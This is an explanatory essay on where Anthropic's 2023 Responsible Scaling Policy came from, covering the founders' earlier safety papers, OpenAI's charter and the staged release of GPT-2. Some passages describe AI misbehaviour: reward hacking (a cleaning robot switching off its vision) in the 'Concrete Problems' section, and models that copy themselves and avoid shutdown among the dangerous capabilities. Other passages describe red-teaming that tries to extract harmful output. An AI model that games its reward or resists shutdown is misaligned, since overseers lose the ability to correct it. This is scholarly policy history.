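# Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy and Its Founders' Earlier Views on AI Risk

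## The policy of September 2023 and two explanations of its origin

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public document in which the San Francisco AI company limited how dangerous a model it would train or release and set out which protections it had to have in place first. The first version took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic calls the document "the RSP", but responsible scaling policy, or RSP, is also the general term for any statement of this kind by an AI developer. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* reproduces a definition from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Under that definition, a developer specifies which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and the conditions under which going further would be too dangerous until the protections improve.

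No AI company had published such a policy before. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and they think these frameworks shaped recent laws in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. By that July it had revised the policy eight times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

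Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may have grown out of concerns about AI that the company's founders had held for years, or it may have been a response to political attention to AI. Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, during the busiest year yet for AI politics.

### Anthropic, its founders and Claude

A group of staff left OpenAI, the developer of the GPT language models, together around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed one of them in May 2024, dates the founding to December 2020; the company's share prospectus dates it to January 2021.

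Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group. Dario had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela its vice president of safety and policy. Jack Clark, a former journalist, had been its policy director. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the 2020 model that led many researchers to expect language models to keep improving as they grew larger. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked with OpenAI, and Sam McCandlish, a researcher there, had led the work on "scaling laws", the regular curves that relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it. Chris Olah had led interpretability research, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

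The prospectus treats those seven as founders. An eighth, Ben Mann, had helped develop GPT-3. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still thinks it "fair to refer to him as a cofounder", although he has no say over the share that carries the founders' votes.

By September 2023 Anthropic was selling access to Claude, a language model that the public could use as a chatbot and businesses could build into their own software. It had released the first Claude in March and Claude 2 in July.

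### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and each level had its own security and deployment measures. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but none that make a catastrophe likely. Anthropic promised to test its models for signs of ASL-3 at set intervals of training compute and time. It also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to put the necessary protections in place.

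Anthropic used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through more computation in training or better algorithms. General ability rises fairly predictably with scale, but particular skills are harder to predict. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a rocket boost. A developer can be confident that its next AI model will be better without knowing whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon, so the developer has to test the model to find out.

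Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic estimated that a thief could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than one per cent of the original training cost. This is why so much of the policy concerns ordinary computer security.

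A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable a catastrophe. Anthropic's main concerns in 2023 were help with weapons, especially biological ones, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself from computer to computer, acquires money and other resources, and avoids shutdown. Testers work around the model's refusals to measure its full ability. Red-teaming tests whether a determined expert can still get harmful output from the finished product with every safeguard switched on. Anthropic expected red-teaming an ASL-3 model to take world-class specialists at least many dozens of hours per topic, and it would release the model only if they failed to get such output. A model could therefore trigger ASL-3 because it had dangerous knowledge and still be fit for release because nobody could extract that knowledge.

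When the policy came out, McCandlish acknowledged to VentureBeat that because Anthropic both releases and tests its models, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". He gave this as a reason for requiring the board to approve any change to the policy.

### Two explanations

According to the prior-planning explanation, the founders already believed that a developer would at some point have to stop and let its safety work catch up, and the RSP carried out that intention. According to the political-response explanation, public and government attention to AI in 2023 prompted or shaped the policy. People who favour the first explanation think Anthropic would have published something like the RSP even if ChatGPT had failed and no minister had taken an interest, though perhaps later, while those who favour the second think it would have published nothing or kept a thinner document for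 internal use.

If the founders planned the policy, a document from before the rush should contain capability thresholds, tests that determine whether training continues, or a promise to stop. General alarm is not enough, since many people were alarmed about AI long before 2023 without proposing to halt training at a set point. The policy's language should also resemble that of the founders' earlier papers and interviews, and the policy's authors should be the founders and people they had known and worked with for years.

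If politics drove the policy, the concrete work should have begun only after officials started to call, and the drafting should have clustered before political events. Much of the vocabulary should come from government proposals and from pledges that Anthropic had recently signed alongside its competitors. The writers should include people whose job is dealing with governments. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft faced the same officials in the same months, so they should also have produced similar documents at about the same time.

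Much of the evidence fits both accounts equally well, so it does little to help choose between them. For example, Amodei told the British summit that policies like Anthropic's were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. This shows that the policy had a political purpose, but not that politics caused it, since founders who had intended for years to influence the law would have said the same.

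Supporters of the two explanations can each quote a different half of a sentence near the front of the policy. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were then developing, "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the US. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals was its evaluation team and became METR later in 2023.

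### Four things to explain

The two accounts are incompatible only if the policy had a single cause, and it very probably had several. Somebody had the idea, somebody turned it into a workable design, people at Anthropic drafted the text, and the company then chose a day to publish it. Politics could have determined the date without influencing the idea.

Participants' statements suggest the same. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the seven founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, one of them (evidently Dario Amodei) recalls first discussing the idea with Christiano in late 2022. They began with a single cap on scaling that would hold until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then came to prefer a series of thresholds, each with tests and stricter measures. By this account, Christiano went away to design the scheme because other companies would be less likely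 to adopt one that came from a competitor. A kind of political calculation was therefore present almost from the start, but it concerned the industry rather than any government.

Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, written several drafts from scratch, and devised the safety levels himself. One of his co-founders worked on it half-time for three months. If those months ran up to publication, they began around the middle of June 2023, when heads of government were already discussing AI. This is good evidence that the founders wrote the policy, and equally good evidence that they wrote it after AI had become a political issue.

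Only one statement directly addresses the timing of the policy's publication, and it is ambiguous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an undated reply to the British government, Anthropic first welcomes the government's support for such policies, then agrees that they are key to managing risk and says it would like all frontier developers to adopt them. The next sentence begins "This motivated the publication" of the RSP. "This" could refer to the government's advocacy, Anthropic's own conviction, or its hope that others would follow. The last two are the more natural readings because they are closest to the pronoun, but Anthropic was writing to a government and had no reason to rule out the first.

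### The dates that matter

Four events divide the period, and the weight of a piece of evidence depends a good deal on which side of them it falls.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and AI becomes a subject of general conversation.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an open letter that calls on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
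- 21 July 2023: Anthropic and six other companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 1 November 2023: the British government opens its AI Safety Summit.

The RSP came out 60 days after the White House commitments and 43 days before the summit. Anything the founders wrote before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot be a reaction to the excitement over it. From that release until March 2023, AI companies were under intense commercial pressure, but governments had hardly begun to act. A conversation with Christiano dated only to "late 2022" could have taken place before or after ChatGPT's release, though in either case well before most of the government activity.

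The later dates need more careful interpretation because people can respond to events before they happen. Britain announced its summit in June 2023, so a company could have spent the summer writing a policy for it. Shared wording also does not establish who borrowed from whom. Anthropic said that its ASL-2 deployment measures "overlap substantially" with the White House commitments, but it had helped to make those commitments and might have brought some of its own practices to them.

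### Documents and memories

Some of the evidence dates from the time. Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast of 4 March 2022, predates ChatGPT, and nobody can have adjusted it to fit later events. The policy itself, Amodei's summit remarks and the written statement to the US Senate in which Kaplan calls the RSP "recently released" are also documents from the time. The people who produced them had interests too, since a company publishes a safety policy partly to look safe. But a dated document still shows what someone was willing to say by that date.

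Recollections are weaker evidence, and the people who offer them have a great deal at stake. Euronews' *Meet the Anthropic founders whose fortunes could grow by billions* (2026) appeared on the day the company's shares began trading. The founders' bias need not always run in one direction. In a public video, they talk among themselves and describe the policy as their own idea, which came from conviction and was worked out with a friend. Speaking to ministers, Amodei credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies and invited governments to take the best elements of each. These accounts may both be true, with the emphasis changing to suit the audience.

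Some recollections can be checked against documents. In the post announcing the rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped in 2023 to start a "race to the top" in which other companies would copy its safeguards. Amodei used the same phrase at the summit, six weeks after the 2023 policy was published, which supports that recollection. Anthropic also wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did so in December 2023, but Google DeepMind did not publish its framework until May 2024, eight months after Anthropic. The error is small and slightly favors Anthropic. The only public evidence for the private conversation of late 2022, on which the prior-planning explanation most depends, is the account of someone who took part in it.

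## What the founders said and did about AI risk before leaving OpenAI

Anthropic's founders wrote a good deal about AI risk between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so they couldn't have been reacting to it. If they already had something like the RSP in mind, their writing from those years should show traces of it.

### A list of research problems

In June 2016, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then AI researchers at Google Brain, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four co-authors. One was Paul Christiano, who was then at Berkeley and later joined OpenAI. *Concrete Problems* proposed a research programme on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from mistakes in building a machine learning system.

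They picked out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its instructions never mentioned vases.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask a human about every object it finds.
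- Safe exploration: it experiments with ways to mop and pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

The designer has specified the wrong goal in the vase and switched-off vision examples. In the phone example, the designer knows the right goal but can't practically check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The mop and factory accidents can happen even when the goal is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from too little data.

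One way to limit a robot's side effects is to penalise it according to how far its surroundings have changed from their starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened had the robot done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps moving.

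"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately kept its problems small in scale. Much of the public discussion at the time was about superintelligent machines, but the paper argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents".

Little of the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reappears in the RSP. "Concrete Problems" discusses systems that do harm because they were built badly. In 2023 Anthropic worried mostly about people who use a working model to do harm, and about models that copy themselves. The 2016 paper also didn't rank systems by how dangerous they were or suggest that anyone should stop building them.

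The paper's origins have more in common with the later policy. In the founders' conversation that Anthropic released in 2024, Amodei recalls that he and Olah started the list partly to put off other work, and wanted to tie a rather abstract subject to the machine learning of the day. Another speaker, evidently Olah, calls it "almost a kind of political project". Few researchers took safety seriously, so the two collected problems that most people would accept as reasonable and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. This speaker talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He now doubts that the paper chose the right problems but thinks it worked as a "consensus-building exercise".

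The author list supports his claim, since it includes researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper's reputation supports it too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the problems with real cases, still describes the list as commonly cited, although it looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks had missed. According to the founders, Amodei and Christiano reasoned similarly in late 2022, when they decided that a scheme for limiting scaling would spread more easily if it didn't come from one company.

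### A promise to stop competing

Amodei moved to OpenAI in 2016 and came to lead its safety team. In April 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published a charter about how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

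OpenAI made this conditional promise to stop more than four years before ChatGPT. Unlike the RSP's promise, it depended on a rival's progress, so OpenAI could keep going while it was ahead, however dangerous its own models became. The clause wouldn't necessarily have slowed the field, because OpenAI would have helped the leader finish. OpenAI appointed no outside judge to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or whether its chances of success had passed 50 per cent.

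In its charter, OpenAI also committed to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", arguing that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. The founders kept a version of that view at Anthropic, and critics have faulted them for it.

The evidence for Amodei's part in the clause comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026, which drew on more than 200 pages of notes he took while at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the notes show that he advocated the clause. He didn't necessarily write it, and OpenAI credited the charter to two years of work with feedback from many people. But his advocacy makes the clause evidence of his own views as well as OpenAI's.

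Staff took the charter seriously. In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published an account of three days at OpenAI's office. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which summarised her account, said the charter had acquired "a quasi-religious quality". Hao also found that the way OpenAI worked in private did not match what it said in public.

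### Scaling as a way to forecast AI

Amodei's safety team also studied how AI improves as developers spend more on training. One of the founders said in the 2024 conversation that the scaling work belonged to the safety team because "forecasting AI trends was important to be able to have us taken seriously". If powerful AI was a long way off, nobody needed to worry about it yet, so anyone who wanted to convince colleagues otherwise needed evidence of how fast AI was improving.

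In *AI and Compute*, an early post from OpenAI, Amodei, Danny Hernandez, Jack Clark and others measured the computation used in the largest training runs and found that it was doubling about every three and a half months. Software Engineering Daily's *OpenAI*, a podcast episode with Amodei, puts the total growth at 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, which would take a little over five years at that rate. The show notes include the caution that models had not necessarily become 300,000 times better, since newer training methods might use computation less efficiently.

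*AI and Compute* presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel replied that the same figures could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Rapid growth in spending shows how hard developers are trying. Judging what they get for the money also requires knowing how ability changes with computation, which later scaling research tried to measure.

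Five of the seven future founders, counting Clark, worked on such questions. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* includes *How AI Training Scales*, which Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Amodei wrote in 2018, and *AI and Efficiency*, which Tom Brown wrote with Hernandez in 2020.

The founders also say they scaled up models in order to train them with human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Early language models were too weak for this to work. One founder recalled in 2024 that human feedback was "the whole reason for scaling these models up". By then scaling had become controversial, and the speaker had good reason to connect it with safety. But Hao, in her later book on OpenAI, reports that Amodei told her much the same in 2019. He wanted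 a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences".

The RSP relies on a way of thinking that the founders developed in their forecasting work. Anthropic later spaced its safety tests by training compute, which makes sense only if compute is a fair guide to ability. Before 2021, though, the group used its forecasts to persuade people that AI was coming, and the forecasting papers did not propose stopping training once models reached a certain point.

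### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence on a familiar subject, it could produce a reasonable continuation about half the time. One founder, evidently Clark, recalls sitting in an airport in England and using the model to write fake news articles. He says he messaged Amodei that it might have huge policy implications, and Amodei replied "Yes."

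*Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark and both Amodeis wrote with four others, announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model, the training code and the data. The usual practice was to publish the paper, code and model together. The paper listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. For the time being, OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and pointed out that researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated when to publish work that others could misuse.

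Many outsiders thought this was absurd for a program like GPT-2, which sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Clark (2024) recalls in *Import AI 375* that some of them saw "weird marketing for a trinket". He and his colleagues were already doing the scaling research, so they saw in GPT-2 all the larger models that would follow it.

In May 2019 OpenAI turned the decision into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, pausing after each to see how people used it, and meanwhile give the bigger ones to selected partners. That month it released a version about a quarter of the full size. Before doing so, it considered how easily people could use each size to generate coherent text, how soon others were likely to copy it, whether anyone had misused the smaller version, and how much demand there was for good uses.

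The half-size version followed in August with a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), whose authors planned to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months, but said in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version might change its plans.

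Neither did. The full model came out in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* sets out what the laboratory and its partners had learned:

- Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07.
- A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
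- OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, which the laboratory thought too unreliable to use alone.
- It had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The credibility scores made OpenAI "more inclined" to release the full model, because the last step up in size had added so little.

The staged release of GPT-2 was the closest the founders came to the RSP while at OpenAI. OpenAI held back a finished model because of what people might do with it, ran studies, and let the results influence the next release. But it had not announced beforehand which results would stop it. It never said, for example, that a credibility score of 8 or a successful propaganda experiment would prevent a release. Instead, it used its judgement to weigh Middlebury's worrying finding against Cornell's reassuring one.

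OpenAI's caution also applied only to release. It had finished training the full GPT-2 before announcing it, and by April, according to Hao's book, it had built a somewhat larger model to show to Bill Gates. In 2023 Anthropic promised to delay training as well.

### What people made of it

Reactions to the August release were mixed. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, called staged release "a useful experiment". Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built a copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but possibly valuable as a precedent.

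Clark also had precedents in mind, and told the magazine that if researchers ever succeeded in building AGI, they would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research. If the AI field had none, he said, somebody would have to create them, and OpenAI was doing that. This is the best public evidence from the time for the prior-planning explanation, because it shows that one of the future founders was already treating a fairly harmless model as practice for a dangerous one in 2019. Anthropic did something similar four years later, when it wrote rules for ASL-3 while its best model was at ASL-2.

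Five years later, Clark was much more critical of the episode. He wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's list did happen, but later than he had expected, mostly with much better models, and so far with less effect. He and his colleagues had run an experiment on fake news but had not done enough to back up the other dangers they named. He suspected that holding the model back had provoked more people into copying it. He also doubted that anyone could have controlled it for long, because GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and he roughly estimated that the same training cost $250 in 2024.

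Clark published this nine months after the RSP, so it isn't evidence of what he thought while Anthropic was writing the policy. Some of his criticisms also apply to the RSP, since a developer that withholds a dangerous model gains only the time others need to catch up. The obvious remedy for his complaint about untested claims is to make restrictions depend on tests, which Anthropic had done by 2023.

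OpenAI took a different lesson from GPT-2. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about the model "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing each generation so that society can get used to it. Staged release could evidently lead to either iterative deployment or an RSP, which weakens any argument that people who had been through the GPT-2 episode were bound to write an RSP.

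### The Microsoft deal

In July 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which had already set up a company that capped investors' returns. OpenAI explained that increasingly powerful AI required a lot of capital for computing (quoted in Willison, 2026). It said the obvious way to raise the money was to build a product, but that doing so would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology to Microsoft instead.

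Amodei's notes give a less favorable account, according to passages from the New Yorker article reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Altman, by then chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to preserve the charter's promise to stop competing and assist. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that allowed Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

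Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

Whether Microsoft's veto gutted the charter is debatable. The New Yorker calls the promise the "merge-and-assist clause", but the published text mentions only assistance. If Microsoft had vetoed a merger, OpenAI could still have stopped competing with a rival, shared its research and lent it staff, although a merger would have been the most complete kind of help. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as one of the arrangements that kept OpenAI's incentives sound. Altman left it out of his new principles in April 2026, writing only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going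 further.

Holden Karnofsky, who was Amodei's brother-in-law and sat on OpenAI's board at the time, objected that the new structure undervalued the nonprofit. How he voted is disputed. According to the New Yorker, notes from the time show that he voted against the structure and that the board recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining, and it provided minutes recording an abstention.

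Amodei wrote his notes privately, years before anyone asked where the RSP came from, so he is unlikely to have shaped them to support Anthropic's account of itself. But they give only his side of a dispute, and journalists made them public when OpenAI and Anthropic were fierce competitors. They are still fairly convincing evidence that in 2019 Amodei put a written promise to stop at the top of his list and checked the detailed terms. Nothing in the notes, as the New Yorker reported them, shows that seeing a vague rule fail led him to want rules with named conditions later.

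### Leaving OpenAI

The founders at first described their departure in mild terms. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022, Daniela Amodei said that the seven of them had wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and its safety. Her brother Dario described the bet as "scaling plus safety". He said they had been making it inside a larger organisation and eventually decided that it would be better to have an organisation devoted entirely to it.

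The founders were more forthcoming in 2024. One said they couldn't continue their work where they were. Another recalled that after GPT-3 and the scaling laws, they could see what was coming and feared a "point of no return" unless they acted together soon. A speaker, evidently Dario Amodei, said that unless you set up the company yourself, you end up repeating the mistakes that had alienated him from the technology industry.

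According to the New Yorker, Dario Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The notes also describe a meeting at which Altman told the Amodeis that a senior executive had said they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. According to someone with second-hand knowledge of the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told the magazine that this was not quite his recollection, and that he had accused them only of "political behavior".

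Altman later called the profile "incendiary" in a post he wrote after somebody threw a petrol bomb at his house, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* reports that he also wrote in the post that he was "not proud of being conflict averse".

The group wanted a different research strategy, and at least one of its leaders had stopped trusting OpenAI's chief executive. On the 2022 podcast, where they were also recruiting, the Amodeis gave only the first reason for leaving. The two motives fit together, because people who think AI may become dangerous and doubt that their chief executive will keep his promises about it have a strong reason to want their own organisation.

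Several founders say they did not want to run a company. "None of us wanted to found a company," one says in the 2024 conversation, adding that they felt it was their duty. Another, evidently Kaplan, says he would never recommend it and regards the company as a means to an end. They said this after the company had succeeded, when it was easier to say. They explain that they needed a company because AI research at this level took a great deal of capital. In these accounts of why they left, none of them mentions a plan to publish rules about when they would stop.

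### The charge that they sped AI up

Critics within the AI safety movement object that the founders had done as much as anyone to bring about the situation they warned of. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and others published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", from which any competitor could learn that larger models would be better and by roughly how much. GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model.

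The most damaging details come from Hao's book, where she writes that after GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible and delay their release to build a lead. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips was considered a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted and other leaders backed him. He soon became vice president of research. After OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and Meta researchers pressed their leaders for the means to build one.

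Doubts about Amodei's caution predate Anthropic. In February 2020 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, tweeted that his confidence in Amodei for safety "is not high", Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* reported.

The founders reply that safety researchers need capable models to study. On the 2022 podcast, Daniela Amodei said that a small language model may ramble when it doesn't know an answer, while a larger one may give a false answer and keep defending it. Someone who studied only small models would never see the second problem. The argument about human feedback follows the same reasoning. After the founders left, OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from using its most capable models.

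This is a good reason to work with large models, but a much weaker one for building the largest in the world and publishing the method. Dario Amodei came close to conceding this on the same podcast. He said that Anthropic should stay "reasonably close to state of the art" without racing ahead or building models "way bigger" than everyone else's, a standard that GPT-3 would not have met.

Defenders of the scaling work can also argue that somebody else would soon have done it. Hao doubts this, because Google's leaders refused to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Yet in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Amodei could already list large models from DeepMind, Google, China, South Korea and Israel. These models came after GPT-3, which had encouraged some of their makers, so they don't show what would have happened without GPT-3.

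### What was still missing in 2020

Before the founders left OpenAI, Amodei had fought for a conditional promise to stop, which OpenAI adopted because it feared a race, and three of the founders had helped hold back a model because of its risks. This supports the view that they already had the motives behind the RSP when they left.

Before leaving OpenAI, the founders had far less of the policy's mechanisms in place. The only numerical trigger in OpenAI's charter was an even chance that a rival would build AGI within two years, which could be met without anyone testing a model. Nobody had listed the abilities that would require stricter protection. The dangers OpenAI named for GPT-2 were things like fake news and spam, and the announcement mentioned biotechnology only as a field with experience of publication debates.

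Required safeguards were also missing. The closest example is a story from the 2024 conversation, in which Daniela Amodei asked her colleagues after GPT-3 whether they had heard of "trust and safety", technology companies' name for the teams that deal with abuse of their products. She had run such teams at the payments company Stripe and thought a language model might need one. Nobody in the story made release depend on having one.

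The widest gap concerns training. If Hao is right, Amodei believed in 2019 that a responsible developer should build the most powerful model it could and be careful about releasing it. By the founders' account, he and Christiano were discussing in late 2022 whether to cap scaling altogether until researchers had solved certain safety problems. At some point in those three years, he came to think that a developer might have to stop building.

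## Anthropic's stated views from its founding to March 2023

Anthropic introduced itself to the public on 28 May 2021 by announcing that it had raised $124 million (Anthropic 2021). It planned to spend the money on making large AI models more reliable, understanding how they work internally, and building human feedback into their development. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, expected the company to focus on research at first and deploy systems later. The announcement contained nothing about catastrophes or circumstances in which Anthropic would stop building models.

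Some of those involved may still have been worried about AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a TIME profile, Perrigo (2024) connects both men to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

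### What the Amodeis said in March 2022

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, nine months after Anthropic's launch, Dario Amodei said that the argument that AI is a threat to humanity had many steps but seemed "at least potentially legitimate". He wasn't sure how valuable it was to talk about it a lot. He preferred to work on language models, which already shared some properties with the systems people feared, and to use them as a laboratory.

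Daniela Amodei talked more about rules. At Stripe, she had been aware every day of how financial regulation constrained the company, and she was amazed that AI was still largely unregulated. She said laboratories that wanted to behave well had no clear guidelines, so each was working them out alone. She hoped that within a few years an industry body would describe what a safe model looked like, but she thought the field first needed agreed ways to measure safety. Anthropic, whose policy team she counted as one and a half people, was helping the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write a framework for managing AI risk.

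Her brother thought that laws probably work best when they formalise what people in the field already regard as best practice. Legislators who write rules for a technology before it exists may not know which categories to use. He relied on similar reasoning 20 months later, when he presented policies like the RSP to the British summit as a prototype for regulation. So he believed before ChatGPT that voluntary practice should come first and law afterwards, and the politics of 2023 gave him an audience for this view.

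Two other parts of the RSP also appear in the interview. Dario Amodei said that every AI company should make sure bad actors can't steal its models. Daniela Amodei explained why Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, which has some legal protection if it puts its public mission ahead of profit. She said shareholders couldn't sue over lost income if Anthropic thought a language model was unsafe and wanted to study it further before selling it. Her example concerned only the release of a finished model, as with GPT-2.

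### Predictable progress and unpredictable abilities

Anthropic's researchers published the technical case for repeated testing in February 2022, between the recording of the Amodeis' podcast interview and its release. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a developer can predict a larger model's overall performance without knowing what it will be able to do. All seven founders and Ben Mann are among its authors, so the argument is a fair guide to what the company's leaders believed.

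The predictable quantity is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word across a broad sample of text. Loss follows a power law and is roughly a × C^−b, where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from earlier training runs. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about the same percentage for small and large models, provided that model size and training data grow in step. A company can work out what a bigger model will cost and be fairly sure it will be better, which makes the investment much less risky.

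Particular abilities don't follow such a smooth curve. Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples from published work:

- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion version 80 per cent.
- Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored below 30 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam at every size under 6 billion parameters, when guessing would have scored 25. At 280 billion it scored 60 per cent.
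- Google trained models to write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

Average performance across many tasks can improve smoothly even when performance on a single task jumps, just as a season's average weather is easier to forecast than one day's. The researchers didn't know when or why these jumps happen. In their experience, most tasks showed none, but jumps weren't especially rare.

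Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. A sum with two digits right and one wrong counts as a failure, so a model that improves steadily at each digit can score near zero for a long time and then climb fast. This offers limited reassurance, because many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. Instructions for a weapon may be useless if one step is wrong but become usable after a modest improvement.

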